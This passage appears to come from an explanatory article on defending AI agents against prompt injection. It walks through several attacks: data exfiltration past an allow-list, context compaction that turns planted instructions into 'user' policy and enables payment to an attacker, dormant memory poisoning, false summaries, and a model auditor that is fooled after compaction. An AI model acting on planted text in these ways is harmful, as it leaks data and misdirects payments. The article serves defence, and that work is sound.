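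Suppose the assistant has a tool for fetching web pages, and ordinary code checks each address against a list of approved sites. Here are two hypothetical ways for the sales figures to get out:

- An unchecked route: the assistant can also preview documents, and the preview program downloads any pictures that a document links to. It makes its own connections, which bypass the check. A planted instruction gets the assistant to preview a document whose picture link contains the figures, so the request for the picture takes them to the outsider's server. The list is correct, because that server isn't on it. The company has to block direct connections and send all traffic through the program that checks addresses.
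- An approved site where strangers can post: the list includes a public forum where suppliers answer technical questions. Every connection goes through the check, which works perfectly. But the outsider can plant an instruction in a forum post, and if the assistant can also post there, it can publish the figures where the outsider will read them. The company has to change the policy, for example by allowing the assistant to read the forum but not post, and by labelling what it reads there as untrusted.

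Reviewing the list wouldn't reveal the preview program, and testing the address-checking code wouldn't reveal the problem with the forum. Finding enforcement errors requires looking for every way an action can happen and confirming that each one goes through the check. To find policy errors, it is better to assume the attacker fully controls the agent and ask what the policy would still allow, as Tiffany and colleagues did with Sapien.

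A policy can also be wrong because it is too coarse. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) studies attacks in which the agent calls a permitted tool but includes personal information that the call doesn't need. The agent already has this information for a legitimate reason, so the attack doesn't require unauthorized access. For example, a passport number belongs in a flight booking but not in a restaurant reservation. A policy that only controls whether the agent may call the booking tool would allow the passport number in both.

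### When a summary replaces the user's request

When a long conversation fills the model's context, the surrounding program has a model condense the earlier messages into a summary, a step called compaction. Before compaction, the program can tell Alex's messages from tool results by their role tags. The summary mixes the two, and its own role tag may be wrong.

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the program inserted the summary as a user message. This is dangerous for systems such as Progent that derive their policy from the latest user message. In one of the paper's examples:

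1. A user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March.
2. The agent reads a transaction containing a planted instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment, because the user asked only a question.
3. The conversation gets too long, and the summary records the blocked payment as unfinished work.
4. At the next request, Progent reads the summary as the user's words and writes a policy that permits one payment, to the attacker.

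The check on each call keeps working, but the policy it enforces has become wrong. After compaction, attacks succeeded in 31 of 100 cases with Progent and 33 of 100 without it.

Progent normally writes one policy per session, which a later summary can't change. Fei and colleagues found this too restrictive, as agents completed the second task in only 7 of 60 sessions. When they had Progent write a new policy for each request instead, agents completed it in 41 of 60.

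The attacker's account number gets into the policy only if the summary keeps it, with probability $s$, and the model that writes the policy then includes it, with probability $c$. The overall rate is $s \times c$. In the main banking tests, $s$ was 0.80 and the overall rate was 0.42, so $c$ was about 0.53.

Warnings in the summary lower $c$. When the summary used a word such as "untrusted" or "suspicious", the policy included the attacker's account or address in 7 of 230 cases, compared with 349 of 536 without such a word. Two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, added a warning to 219 of the 220 summaries in which they kept an account or address that came from a planted instruction. But they rarely added one when the attacker wrote the account number as ordinary data.

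In the most worrying test, the user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked what was in a notice. The attacker had written the notice, which contained a different account number but no instruction. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies that GPT-4o wrote from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91 per cent of cases, and those that GPT-5.5 wrote from it allowed this in 59 per cent. Policies that the models wrote from the user's own messages never allowed it.

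A better summariser can't fully solve this. Let $p_L$ be the probability that the system accepts an account number from a legitimate record, and $p_A$ the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's imitation. If the system has only the text to go on, then

$$p_L - p_A \le \text{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

Here $P_L$ and $P_A$ are the probability distributions of the text the system reads in the two cases, and TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart they are. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If an attacker copies the landlord's notices perfectly, the distance is 0, and the system accepts the false number exactly as often as a real one.

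Removing account numbers from the summary doesn't work either. Of 410 banking policies based on summaries without the attacker's account number, 78 still allowed the payment, many because they didn't restrict the recipient.

The researchers' repair gives the agent and the policy writer different inputs. The agent can still read the summary, but the policy writer receives only the user's own messages:

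1. When a message arrives from the user, trusted code attaches an authentication code, computed with a secret key as in a macaroon.
2. At compaction, trusted code copies all the user's messages unchanged and computes another code over the complete, ordered list.
3. Before anyone writes a new policy, a gate checks the codes, the order and the number of messages. If anything is wrong, the agent gets a policy that permits nothing.

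Messages from tools that the operator marks as trusted can go through the same process. The order and number of these messages matter because an attacker might replay an old instruction or leave out a later cancellation.

Fei and colleagues tested the gate in 40 attacked sessions:

| Policy comes from | What the agent reads | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| the summary | summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
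| the user's messages, through the gate | summary as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| the user's messages, through the gate | summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| the user's messages, through the gate | the user's messages | 1 | 26 |
| the request, with no compaction | the whole conversation | 2 | 27 |

The one attack that got through the gate had also succeeded without compaction. The gate doesn't narrow a broad request, so if Alex asks the assistant to pay whoever the notice names, the policy may let the attacker choose the recipient. It also treats anything Alex pastes into a message as Alex's own words. The researchers tested the gate on replayed benchmark sessions and have not yet built it into a product.

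OpenAI's Codex uses a simpler fix, labeling summaries as the assistant's text so that its automatic reviewer doesn't treat them as the user's. The researchers' version of this fix worked as well as the gate while everything stayed inside one running program, but it accepted old or spliced messages from a saved file that the agent could edit.

### Memories that lose their source

Some assistants also save notes for later sessions. If an assistant saves planted text, that text can affect its actions long after the original task ends. *MemPoison* (2026) describes memories that stay dormant until a request contains a particular trigger, so a test could miss them if it covers only the session in which the assistant read the text.

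*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways for text to get into an agent's memory and six classes of attack that exploit them. On the paper's benchmark, agents that saved and retrieved memories more readily were easier to attack. The paper also finds that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover these attacks.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, explains three ways for a memory to lose its untrusted label:

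| How the label gets lost | What could happen in Alex's office | Louck's rule |
|---|---|---|
| the agent summarises the text | the assistant saves the outsider's account number in a note of its own | a note is only as trusted as its least trusted source |
| a trusted tool repeats the text | a trusted document tool returns the outsider's text | the result of a tool call is untrusted if any of its inputs are |
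| several planted texts agree | three web pages give the same false account number | repeated untrusted text doesn't count as confirmation |

In Louck's system, TMA-NM, trusted code records where each memory came from when the agent saves it. The agent can use a value from an untrusted memory in a consequential action only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that exact action. For example, an outsider's account number could stay in memory, but the agent couldn't use it to change a payee without that confirmation or approval.

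In tests with eight models, attacks that disguised a memory's source succeeded up to 68 per cent of the time against other types of defence, but never against TMA-NM. Louck designed both the benchmark and the defence, so independent tests would be valuable. A program also verified TMA-NM's rules in all 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. Both results assume that the source labels are correct when the agent saves a memory. An attacker who controls a trusted tool could still supply one of the two confirmations.

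*When Agents Remember Too Much* (July 2026) describes defences against memory poisoning as an emerging area with little dedicated work. According to the paper, most of that work deals with attackers who can reach the memory or the agent directly. An outsider who attacks by emailing Alex needs neither kind of access.

### False answers that need no forbidden call

Suppose Alex asks the assistant to summarise the week's emails from suppliers. The outsider has sent one in a supplier's name, saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the finance department has confirmed the new account. The assistant includes the claim in its summary. Alex believes it, logs in to the payment system and enters the new account number.

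The assistant called only `read_mail`, as Alex had asked. A policy on tool calls checks tools, arguments and labels against its rules, and all of them comply here, but it doesn't check whether the assistant's answer is true. The payment system then receives a genuine request from Alex, who has the right to make it.

Narisetty and colleagues list such harms among the limits that action controls have by design and note that CaMeL explicitly excludes them. Louck's system can show users where an untrusted memory came from, which Louck says reduces but does not eliminate the problem of biased answers.

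Forbidding untrusted text in answers would stop the assistant from summarising email. It would be more practical to have the surrounding program display each email's authenticated sender next to the summary. Alex could then see that the claim came from an address outside the supplier's domain. A better model might notice a clumsy lie, but the limit Fei and colleagues proved also applies here, so a model with only the text can't distinguish a perfect imitation from the real thing. The payment system should therefore require the same verification of a new account number whether Alex or the assistant enters it.

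### Can human approval catch the rest?

When a policy can't decide, many of these systems ask the user. Narisetty and colleagues object that this lets attackers target the user's judgement and leads to approval fatigue, in which people get so many requests that they stop examining them, but they give no measurements of this fatigue. Willison also predicted "dialog fatigue", and *ToolFence* similarly warns that users accept the vast majority of prompts.

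A high acceptance rate doesn't prove fatigue, though. If Alex gets 20 requests a day and one in a thousand is harmful, Alex will see a harmful one about every 50 working days. Alex should accept the other 99.9 per cent, so a careful reader would have nearly the same acceptance rate as someone who always clicks "yes". To measure fatigue, researchers would need to insert harmful requests and count how many of them people approve, ideally after weeks of ordinary use.

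The content of the request also matters. Many successful attacks in the study by Nasr and colleagues presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. A person who sees only that explanation could be misled by it as easily as the model was.

One cautious approach is to test a system as if the user approved everything, because if it remains secure, approval fatigue can't do much damage. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Progent's developers tested it as if the user approved every policy change, and adaptive attacks succeeded only about 0.5 to 4.2 per cent of the time.

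Another option is to have a model review the agent's actions, since a model isn't subject to fatigue, but the text that misleads the agent can also mislead the reviewing model. Fei and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a model-based auditor, on a bank transfer to an attacker. Before compaction, it flagged the transfer in 38 of 40 cases. After compaction, when it was given the summary instead of the user's request, it allowed the transfer in 42 of the 180 cases where the summary had kept the attacker's account number and in 8 of the 162 where it had not.

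Human approval is most useful when the approver has information that the attacker couldn't have supplied. For example, the approver can phone the supplier to check a change of payee.
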